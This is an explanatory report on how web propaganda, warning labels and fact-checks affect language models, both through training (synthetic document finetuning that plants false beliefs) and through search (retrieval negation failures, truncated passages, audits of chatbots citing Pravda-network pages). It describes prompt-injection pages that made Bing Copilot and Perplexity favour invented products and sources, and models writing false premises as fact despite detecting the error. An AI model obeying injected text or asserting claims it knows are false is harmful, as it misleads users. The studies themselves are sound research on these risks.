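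The amounts of false text used in synthetic document finetuning are especially hard to apply to web propaganda. The generated documents made up about half of the training mixture and were all consistent with each other. Slocum and colleagues typically adjusted the model's parameters after every eight documents, so nearly every adjustment pushed the model towards the claim. During pretraining, each adjustment reflects a much larger batch of documents, and most batches would contain no page about the claim. The pretraining data might also include accurate reports about the same event.

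The order of training also differs. Slocum and colleagues tested their models immediately after training them on the false documents. Models learn from web text during pretraining, and later training can weaken its effect.

Pretraining may be easier for the propagandist in one respect. In finetuning, the generated documents may have to displace a correct answer that the finished assistant has already been trained to give. In pretraining, a false story can appear in the training data before any other text about the event. If no accurate account follows, planting the story may take fewer documents than finetuning would suggest.

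## Training experiments on text that labels or corrects a false claim

In the experiments described so far, the planted text presented the false claim as true. An honest fact-check repeats a claim to deny it, so a careful reader should believe the claim less afterward. But pretraining only requires the model to predict the words on the page, including the claim, without judging whether the claim is true.

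### How a denial could teach the claim

For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term in the training loss is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, given all the text before it. No term depends on whether the text is true. Suppose a page reads "The following report is false. Foreign saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge." The loss falls if the model gives "saboteurs" a higher probability after "Foreign", whether or not the page includes the first sentence.

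Training on this page directly teaches the model only that the claim is more likely after a warning. The claim may also become more likely in other texts, depending on which parameters change. Some parameters affect predictions mainly when the warning is present, while others affect them whenever a text is about the bridge. Training can change both kinds, because both help to predict the page.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole claim is a single token and that the model at first gives it a probability of 2% (odds of 1 to 49), with or without a warning. Training on many labelled pages then raises the probability after a warning to 90% (odds of 9 to 1), which multiplies the odds by 441. If the two kinds of parameters contribute equally, each multiplies the odds by 21, since 21 × 21 = 441. Without a warning, only the shared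 parameters have an effect, so the odds are 21 to 49, a probability of 30%. The table compares this with the two extreme cases.

| Parameters that change | Claim after a warning | Claim without a warning | Loss on the claim in a labelled page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those tied to the warning | 90% | 2% | 0.11 |
| Both kinds equally | 90% | 30% | 0.11 |
| Only the shared ones | 90% | 90% | 0.11 |

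In all three cases the loss falls from 3.91 to 0.11, so training on the labelled pages does not favour the first outcome. Training on other pages can. If the corpus also contains ordinary reports that give corroded steel as the cause, a model that assigns a high probability to saboteurs will predict those reports badly, and training on them will push the shared parameters back. In a data void there are few such reports. A real model's parameters don't divide cleanly into two kinds, so the example shows that training on a denial could teach a model the claim, but not how often this happens.

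The position of the denial also matters. The model predicts each token only from the text before it, so a verdict at the end of an article cannot affect how it predicts the claim in the headline. An article that starts with the claim teaches the model to produce the claim and then deny it. Learning the denial should help when a user asks whether saboteurs cut the bridge's cables, because the question already contains the claim. Learning to produce the claim is more likely to do harm when a user asks an open question, such as what happened to the bridge.

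Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, found that language models of the time often handled negated sentences incorrectly, and they changed the training loss to address this. They added an "unlikelihood" term, which penalises a model for giving a high probability to chosen words, and based it on negated sentences from ordinary text. This reduced the error rate of BERT, an early language model, to 4% on a test of negated facts. Newer models understand denials much better when they read them, but may not take them into account when they learn from text.

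### False documents with a warning at the top

In their work on synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues generated documents that treated a false claim as true and put a warning at the top of each one. The short warning said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The detailed one also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. After finetuning, the researchers questioned the models without showing them a warning.

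Both versions reduced belief in the most blatant falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. A more conspicuous label, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", also reduced belief only in blatant falsehoods. The same was true when the researchers trained on conversations instead of documents and put the warning in the user's question or the assistant's answer. Invented news stories are usually plausible, so such warnings would probably do little to stop a model from learning them.

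When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified the disclaimer and classified the text as false. Even without a warning, the original model rated the documents for most claims as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. The researchers also taught a model about the method by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, and then planted false claims in it as successfully as before. They suggest that models either don't use their ability to detect false documents during training, or detect them and learn the content anyway.

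A prefix can still limit some effects of finetuning. Models trained on the generated documents alone sometimes brought up the planted claim in answers to barely related questions. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting a meaningless tag before each document, excluding the tag from the loss, and adding ordinary web pages to the training data. The models then brought up the claim unprompted much less often, apparently because they had learned to mention it mainly after the tag. They still treated it as true when a question concerned it, even without the tag.

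The wording of a denial may also make a difference. In an informal finetuning test on one false claim, a bare statement that the document was false had little effect, while a denial of similar length from a credible expert reduced belief significantly. So did attributing the document to a well-known fiction author. But because the test used only one claim, the model may have learned only to disbelieve that claim, not to heed denials in general. The experimenter later agreed that this and differences in phrasing explained much of the result, since any mention of athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, seemed to matter a great deal. The test is therefore weak evidence that experts' denials work better, though it suggests that a denial should name what it denies.

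### Why telling a model to pretend worked

Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a false account was true. The instruction described the account and stated that it was false. This training prevented belief in every kind of claim when the models were tested without the instruction. A similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in blatant falsehoods but only reduced belief in other claims. The researchers think the conversations changed how the model behaves when it plays a role, but not its normal, truthful behaviour.

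Two studies of a technique called inoculation prompting suggest how this could happen. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Trained on these answers alone, the model picked up both habits. When every training example also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English if the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which reduced the pressure on the model to change in general.

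The bridge example shows why surprise matters. Suppose an instruction to pretend already raises the claim's probability to 80% before training. To reach 90%, the odds only have to rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the shared parameters contribute half of this change in log-odds, they multiply the claim's odds without the instruction by 1.5, which raises its probability from 2% to about 3%, instead of 30%.

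Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found evidence for this account. Instructions that produced an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at keeping the model from learning it, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. They couldn't make the comparison in the fifth because none of the instructions produced the behaviour at first. The method was also sensitive to wording, and changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

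This may explain why a warning has less effect than an instruction to pretend, because knowing that a document is false barely helps a model predict which false claim it contains. But the detailed warnings summarised the false account and still failed for plausible claims, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation. Both inoculation studies also studied habits, such as speaking Spanish or cheating on coding tests, and models may learn factual claims differently.

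Models can learn to connect a claim to its context if the training data makes the connection useful. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. On simple questions, the rate at which the model acted on new facts in the tag rose from 9% before this training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The training data also included ordinary questions with no tag or an irrelevant one, paired with the original model's answers. Like the accurate reports in the bridge example, these trained the model to keep its old behaviour when the tag was missing. The resulting model could still tell real things from invented ones about as well as before, whereas models finetuned on a single false fact lost much of this ability.

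Fiction is a naturally occurring example of this. Pretraining corpora contain a great deal of text about Hogwarts, and the models in that study identified it as fictional. Many pages discuss Hogwarts as part of a story, so a model can learn from them that it isn't real. A fabricated news story that only a few fact-checkers have denied has far less text marking it as false.

### False and corrected posts about the Australian bushfires

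Tian and Rizoiu tested replacing false text with accurate text instead of adding warnings to it. They used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had falsely said that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over fire-related offences of all kinds, and only 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

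The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They ran each version three times, then gave every model twelve prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which text each model was trained on.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
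|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Ten of the twelve questions did not mention arson, but the answers to them contained 13 of the 15 false assertions. The false posts had therefore changed the model's unprompted claims about the fires, as well as its answers to questions about arson. The number of false assertions varied considerably between runs, at 5, 2 and 8 out of 12.

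Training on the corrected posts mostly avoided this, but the model still did not learn the facts accurately. It often gave the number of people who had faced charges as 14 instead of 24. Models trained on neutral text gave fewer wrong numbers, probably because they seldom mentioned charges. Training on corrections can therefore make a model mention a subject more often without making it reliable on the details.

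The experiment did not include debunking. The researchers excluded the one rebuttal they found among the Facebook posts, and their corrected versions replaced the false story with the police account. The result shows that accurate text about an event is much safer than false text about it, but the experiment did not test accurate text that also repeats the false claim.

A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. After training on text with the phrase "arrests for arson", the model asserted such arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the number was 24 and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. After training on text that described people facing charges over alleged deliberate fires, the model never asserted arrests for arson, even when the number was 183. The model therefore learned the false story from the wording, and the number made little difference.

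A fact-check that corrects only one detail can repeat the wording that taught the model the story. An article headed "Police arrested 24 arsonists, not 183", for example, would change only the number. Testing a chatbot by searching its answers for the false number can also miss false assertions. After training on the Facebook posts, only 7 of the 15 false assertions gave the number 183, while the others mentioned 13 or 133 arrests.

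About a quarter of the way through training, the models trained on false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 answers about how many people faced charges. By the end, they gave it in only 3, but their answers had not become more accurate. The researchers checked whether each answer fell on the right side of two thresholds, 50 and 100, and errors rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on corrected posts made 48 errors at the end, compared with 68 for models trained on neutral text, so the corrected posts helped on this measure. In a separate test, the researchers put the correct legal distinctions into the prompt, and the models trained on false posts no longer claimed that people had been arrested for arson in any of 12 answers.

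### Correcting a model after false training

A refutation usually appears later than the false story, sometimes after a model has learned the story. Tian and Rizoiu used false statements about capital cities to test whether later training could correct such a model. They checked whether the model preferred the true capital when asked directly. They also had it play a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to pick one of eight city cards.

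Further training on unrelated text did not remove the false claims. In one experiment, the number of answers that named the planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In two other models, one from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, all or nearly all of the false answers remained after training on fresh unrelated text. Training on the true statements removed the false answers, and they did not return after further training on other subjects. Waiting for a false claim to fade may not work, which is a reason to publish accurate accounts.

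A model could answer correctly and still make the wrong decision. In one design, the researchers trained a model on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained it on the true ones. Afterward, it preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. A model that had never seen the false statements picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same training on the true ones.

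Tian and Rizoiu describe this as correction failing to restore the decisions that depend on a fact. But the models trained on false claims had picked the right card in 81% to 94% of games before the correction, so the correction itself caused most of the drop in accuracy. The corrected models did not go back to the planted capitals either, picking them in only 25 of 825 games. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. This looks more like a general loss of ability than a lingering false belief.

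The loss also depended on whether the researchers added false statements alongside the true ones, as would happen on the web. When they did, the corrected models still got 82.7% of games right, down from 88.8%. The experiments also used large doses, with false sentences making up between a fifth and a third of the training tokens in the main comparisons. They give some evidence that fact-checks will damage a model's reasoning, but stronger evidence that researchers should test more than its direct answers.

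The game also revealed effects that did not show up in answers to direct questions. At a lower dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which it switched from the true card to the planted one. A refutation could likewise leave a model's answer to "Is this claim true?" unchanged and still affect what it says or does in other contexts.

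### Comparison with human readers

People can also accept a correction but still rely on the false claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read that something caused a fire, then learn that it did not, but still mention it when they explain what happened. Tian and Rizoiu note that causal explanations are especially hard to correct in such research, and that people tend to remember the gist of a story longer than its exact figures. The bushfire models similarly lost the number 183 but retained the arrests.

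The illusory truth effect, by contrast, comes from repetition alone and occurs even in people who know the claim is false. Churina and colleagues use it as an analogy for repeated text in training, while noting that models lack cognition in the human sense. The analogy is unreliable even for repetition within a prompt. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared four models' ratings of statements they had already seen in a simulated social media feed with their ratings of new statements. Repetition raised one model's truth ratings and all of another's ratings, including those for interest and importance. A third model rated repeated statements as slightly less true, and the fourth gave them somewhat higher ratings for truth but lower ones for other qualities. The repeated text was in the models' prompts, so the results do not show what repetition does during training.

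A third idea from psychology, the backfire effect, is that a correction can make people believe a claim more strongly. Some early experiments found this, but later ones mostly failed to reproduce it, and many researchers now think it is rare. The backfire effect would be a poor explanation for the results with models. People in those experiments supposedly defended a view they already held, whereas a model could learn a claim from a refutation simply because the text contains it.

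Even where people and models show similar results, the remedies may differ. A person who reads "this is false" can decide to ignore what follows but may later forget to do so. A model may recognise the same warning when asked about it and still learn the text that follows as if the warning were missing.

### How far this applies to real fact-checks

The documents that Slocum and colleagues used were very different from a typical fact-check. They began with a warning of a few sentences at most, then supported the false claim for about 500 tokens. A fact-check usually attributes the claim to someone else and spends most of its length on evidence against it. The documents were more like a page that reproduces a hoax in full under a "false" banner, or a social media post with a short warning attached.

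A fact-check can also supply an alternative answer. If many pages report that corroded steel brought down the Tarnholt bridge, "corroded steel" becomes a more probable answer to questions about the cause, and "saboteurs" a less probable one. Experiments on people have likewise found that a correction works better when it offers another explanation. But when a scandal is invented, there is often no true account to replace it. A fact-checker may only be able to report that a politician does not own a French villa.

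Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on training with real fact-checks in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and an existing research dataset, and paired each with a correction based on fact-checkers' work. They mixed these pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and accurate answers, and finetuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. The models rejected an average of 45.8% of 200 false claims outside the training data before finetuning, and 76.0% after.

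Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. Models trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. In the main experiment, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also rose by about 12 points. These results show that seeing false claims need not harm a model if it learns to correct them.

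However, the models learned from the training pairs how to respond to a claim, whereas models trained on a web page also learn to predict the claim itself. The rejection test also contained only false claims, so a model that had become too ready to reject claims would still score well. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk of excessive refusals. They did not test whether the models would state the false claims when asked open questions, where the bushfire models made most of their errors.

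The small number of fact-checks is another reason to doubt the threat. In one sample, Operation Overload's fakes attracted an average of about five articles each, or 5,000 tokens at a generous 1,000 tokens per article. In the synthetic document experiments, belief in a claim usually appeared after training on 1 to 5 million tokens, at least 200 times as many, from documents that supported the claim throughout. A few fact-checks are therefore unlikely to plant a belief on their own, unless pretraining on a subject with no other coverage requires far less text than finetuning. They could still add to the effect of hundreds of pages that assert the claim, or counteract it. Which happens probably depends on how much of each article repeats the claim and how much states the truth.

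A direct test would train separate copies of the same model on equal amounts of plain assertions, assertions under a warning, and real fact-checks, all about the same claims. It would need to include open questions as well as direct ones, and a version of the fact-checks in which the text extraction software has lost the verdict.

Fake fact-checks instead put the "fake" label on the truth. If such labels have little effect on what models learn, a post that reads "Fake: corroded steel brought down the Tarnholt bridge" may do little to discredit the inspectors' finding, and might even teach models the real cause. The post's second half, "True: foreign saboteurs cut the cables", is a plain assertion, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the fact-check layout would make it less effective. The format would then do little in training to help a propagandist plant a story, except that a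 quality filter may be more likely to keep the text. If the aim is only to spread doubt about a true report, the format might work on people but fail on models.

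## Laboratory tests of search and retrieved text

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim its model never learned in training. The model writes search queries, a search engine ranks pages, and the model answers from the text it receives, which may be a whole page, a passage or just a search-result snippet. A fact-check about the Tarnholt bridge could help or do harm at each of these steps.

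| Step | How the fact-check could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing queries | Its verdict leads the model to search for the inspectors' findings | Its description of the hoax leads the model to search for the original story |
| Ranking pages | It appears beside the false pages when someone asks about saboteurs | It brings up the sabotage story for someone who only asked about the bridge |
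| Selecting text | The passage includes the verdict | The passage includes the claim but not the verdict |
| Writing the answer | The model reports that inspectors rejected the claim | The model drops the verdict to keep the answer short |

### Why a claim and its denial rank alike

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether retrieval systems can distinguish a statement from its negation. The test used 2,556 pairs of passages that were almost identical except for a negation. In one pair, the first passage said steel had replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, while the second said it had replaced nickel there too. Each pair had two questions, such as which countries had replaced nickel and which had not. A system got credit only if it ranked the right passage first for both questions, so random guessing would score 25%. Three people each ranked ten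 sampled pairs without a mistake.

In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the test with newer systems. The table shows the best scores from the original study and from the systems they added.

| Type of system | Best score in 2023 | Best new system in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder: represents question and passage separately | 11.1% | 39.0% |
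| Cross-encoder: reads question and passage together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Language model asked to put passages in order | Not tested | 77.3% |

Apart from the one that scored 39.0%, every bi-encoder scored below 23%. Bi-encoders are still useful for searching large collections because they can process every page in advance. Cross-encoders and language models are much slower, so search systems typically use them only to reorder a shortlist.

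A bi-encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and typically scores a passage d for a question q by their dot product, q · d. The difference between the scores of two passages is therefore:

q · d₁ − q · d₂ = q · (d₁ − d₂)

Weller and colleagues found that the vectors of paired passages were nearly identical, so this difference is small for any question. The two questions in a pair are also similar, so the same passage tends to rank higher for both. The system then gets no credit for the pair, so it can score worse than random guessing.

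Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, suggest that training may be partly responsible. Training pushes apart the vectors of texts about different things, but a statement and its denial are about the same thing. When the researchers sorted some of the NevIR pairs by type of negation, systems did better with words such as "not" than with negative prefixes or verbs such as "deny". Fact-checkers use all of these forms, including prefixes, as when they call a claim "unfounded".

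Low scores on this test are not necessarily bad for fact-checkers. Weller and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because both passages would be relevant to them. For a question such as "Did saboteurs cut the cables of the Tarnholt bridge?", a search system that ignores negation may return the fact-check along with the false story. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, saw this in Google searches, where statements such as "aspartame is safe" also returned pages that argued the opposite.

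Such a system also has little basis for ranking the denial higher. If many sites carry the false story and only one refutes it, the false pages could fill most of the results. The NevIR tests cannot measure how often this happens, because they compared only two passages at a time. Commercial search engines also use other information, such as links between pages.

### What the model gets to read

Even if the fact-check ranks highly, the model may receive only part of it. To imitate a typical retrieval system, Wan and colleagues divided each page into overlapping 512-token windows, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one, and kept the window most similar to the question. They did not explicitly include the page's address, date or headings.

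Suppose this system processes a 1,000-token fact-check that states the sabotage claim in its first sentence and rejects it only after token 800. No window would contain both the claim and the rejection. The first window may well be the best match for a question about saboteurs, and the model would then read the claim without the rejection. Putting "No" right after the claim avoids this, unless the system shows the model an even shorter excerpt.

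Similar losses occur with other kinds of text. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a passage that praised a travel company's new platform but was cut off from the sentence explaining that the platform was for online booking. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) warns that a qualifying clause can end up in the neighbouring passage. Weller and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which Google Search took a University of Utah list of things not to do during a seizure, such as holding the person down, and displayed it as if it were advice.

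Chatbots also often search without opening any of the pages they find. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed after its training data ended. With its normal web search, the model opened no page in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched. In one of these cases, it received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after his successor had taken over.

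The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same saved search results. Overall, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, because the least accurate model was also the one that most often opened no page. But the researchers also tested two models on about 50 outdated claims about athletes. One accepted 14 of 50 when it had to find the right page itself and none when the page was already in its prompt. The other accepted 11 of 47 when it had to find the page and 1 of 50 when it was given the page.

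These experiments involved outdated facts, not refutations, but it is reasonable to infer that chatbots also miss a fact-checker's verdict when it is outside the snippet or passage they read.

### Whether models heed a refutation they can read

A warning at the top of a false document did little to stop models from learning plausible claims during training, but a model that reads a refutation while answering can use the verdict directly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested how well models could reproduce the verdicts of the American fact-checker PolitiFact. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong labels, by an average of 233%. The increases ranged from 21% to 351%.

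This shows that models can use a refutation, at least under favourable conditions. The summaries came from the same fact-checker whose verdicts the models had to reproduce, and no propaganda site supplied a competing account. As the study's title indicates, the models needed the summaries even when they could reason at length and search the web.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested a system that checked claims in a separate step before writing about them. When a user asked for an article based on a claim, the system searched for the claim, retrieved five documents and had a model judge whether they supported it. If they contradicted it, the system did not pass the request to the model that wrote articles. The system produced much less misinformation this way. The result does not show that the writing model would have acted on the documents on its own, because the decision was made before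 the request reached it.

A model can also give the wrong answer after reading the right one. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a prompt that named a footballer's former club as the current one, followed by the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. They then measured how strongly each layer (one of the model's successive processing stages) favoured each club. When two of the models answered wrongly, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The models had probably learned the old club in training, and the prompt also named it, so the test cannot show which mattered more. But it suggests that a claim planted in training could sometimes persist even when a search finds the correction.

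### How models settle conflicts between pages

When search returns both a false story and its refutation, the model has to choose between them. Wan and colleagues studied this choice with disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models pairs of real passages with opposite answers and told them to rely only on those passages. They paired each passage with several opposing ones and calculated how often the model's answer agreed with it.

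Every model except GPT-4 was more likely to give the answer a passage supported if the passage closely matched the question. When the researchers edited passages to be more explicitly about the question, the passages had considerably more influence on the answer. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or reduced that influence.

This could help fact-checkers, who often put the exact question in the headline. But a fake fact-check can do the same, and a real one's evidence and careful tone might not give it an advantage. However, these models date from 2023 and had no information about who published each passage. Newer chatbots that see a page's address could give more weight to its source.

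A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its sources disagree. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that when models were given evidence that contradicted the correct answer, their confidence tended to fall, but mostly not by a statistically significant amount. A user may therefore get no hint that the chatbot found a page that contradicts its answer.

### Routine tasks that suppress corrections

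People often ask chatbots to write or summarise something rather than to check whether it is true. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found that such requests can stop a model from correcting an error it can detect. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests with a false premise and checked each one by hand. One request was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, though the car launched in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out the error when it received the request alone. When the user added that the text was for a literature review and asked the model to include nothing beyond what they had outlined, it wrote about a 2008 launch as fact.

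The researchers tested eight models in early 2026. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the premises when they appeared alone, but accepted 259 of those (90%) when they were part of a larger task. Qwen3.5-Plus had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 31%.

These rates overstate how often a single request would go wrong. The researchers tried up to ten versions of each task and counted a premise as accepted if the model accepted it in any of them. In a separate comparison of the parts of a request, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4% when all the parts were present.

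In the same comparison, details about the user and their project increased acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points on average, while a length limit added 8.9 points and an instruction to leave out extra commentary added 10.1. Telling the model not to verify the basics had a much larger effect on some models, raising GPT-5.1's acceptance rate from 18% to 61%.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the models still detected the errors. They examined one, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that it assigned the false words about the same probability whether or not it went on to correct them. Telling the model to check facts restored the correction in only about a fifth of the cases where the task had suppressed it. Adjusting the model's internal activity restored 58%, but lowered its score on a reasoning test from 78% to 61%.

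In these tests, the user's request contained the false claims, and the models did not search the web. The same pressure might lead a chatbot to omit a fact-checker's verdict from a short summary, but the experiment did not test this. If a news story is invented, the chatbot may also have no prior knowledge of it, so the retrieved verdict could be its only reason to doubt the claim.

### Planted pages

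Researchers have also planted pages to see how they affect commercial chatbots. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr set up 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets. Some contained prompt injections, text that a model mistakes for instructions. The researchers then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search for the products and recommend one.

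When one invented camera's page contained a prompt injection, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as a similar rival. Without the injection, Bing always recommended both, so the attack worked by making Bing recommend the rival less often. In a comparison with real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

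A planted page could also influence how the chatbot treated other sites. In one test, a page made Bing cite only a chosen news outlet, but this worked at most 25% of the time. When several pages competed this way, they all tended to lose recommendations, and Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. Competing propaganda operations might also weaken each other, though the researchers tested this only with products.

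Most of the searches named the researchers' own website, because the new pages would not otherwise have ranked highly enough to appear. The tests therefore show what a planted page can do once a chatbot finds it, but not how likely a chatbot is to find it. In one exception, the researchers added a prompt injection to their laboratory's existing GitHub page, which already ranked highly. GPT-4 Omni and Perplexity then repeated the injected claim that the page was the most reliable source about the laboratory, even though the question did not name a website. Bing Copilot and Perplexity also often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, which was the top search result.

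Unlike a false news story, a prompt injection gives the model instructions. The researchers found that promotional text addressed to the chatbot sometimes worked without explicit instructions, so a filter for instructions would not stop every attack. But the result may not apply to questions about real events. A chatbot choosing between invented cameras has little to go on except the sellers' claims, whereas one asked why a bridge collapsed may also find the inspectors' report.

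## Audits of chatbots in public use

In an audit, researchers ask ChatGPT, Gemini and other public chatbots about known propaganda and classify the answers. They choose the questions and decide what counts as a bad answer. Differences in these choices explain much of the variation in published rates of bad answers about Russian propaganda, which range from 5% to about 70%.

### NewsGuard's 33% and two replies

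Much of the debate goes back to an audit by NewsGuard. In March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The questions covered 15 false stories that the network had promoted (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots accepted the false story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

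NewsGuard wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes the manipulation to training data instead. The false answers often linked directly to Pravda articles, which suggests that the chatbots found those pages by searching. NewsGuard's audit does not show that any model learned the stories in training.

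NewsGuard's follow-up two months later, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), found that the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. This figure includes non-responses, so it is not comparable with the earlier 33%. If the inconclusive answers in March also count as failures, the March rate was about 52%, and the chatbots had improved considerably. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers AI companies a product for blocking false claims.

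*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported very different results from a test on 22 April 2025. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five concerned obscure details from stories on Pravda sites. The chatbots supported the false claim in 21 answers (5%). They linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), and four of these used the link to support the claim.

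Of the 34 answers with links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the obscure questions, out of 160 answers to each set. None of the 96 answers about the three widely debunked claims had such links. Almost all the links came from Copilot.

The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and coding rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also objected that NewsGuard had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for answers that identified disinformation, but outsiders cannot check how it sorted the answers without the coding rules.

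ISD counted citations instead of false claims. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. These sources included state media such as RT, sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies and covert propaganda sites. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network. The questions were about broad subjects, such as peace talks and refugees, that many other sites had covered.

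### Larger audits in 2026

Audits published in 2026 reached conflicting conclusions. FDD, a Washington think tank, found in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that major chatbots cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. It counted any propaganda "aligned with" the interests of America's adversaries, a much broader category than state media. In May, Greene and Shapiro (2026) published *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*. They sampled documented propaganda and news items, generated questions from them automatically and tested five models. The models reproduced Kremlin arguments and cited propaganda outlets substantially less often than earlier audits with few questions had suggested. Both were particularly rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches for information about Ukraine.

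*GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examined a single outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin created the foundation to spread propaganda, though it presents itself as a human rights organisation, and the EU has sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 of its narratives from ten articles, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026), and collected 3,000 answers from five models, an average of 12 per narrative from each model.

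In 16.6% of the answers, the model did what the operation wanted, as the lead researcher puts it in Miller (2026), *AI Manipulation*. In another 30.9%, it discussed the claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. The remaining 52% refuted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In one answer, a model from the French company Mistral endorsed the claim that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in a cryptocurrency mining network at state power plants, and cited the foundation as its source.

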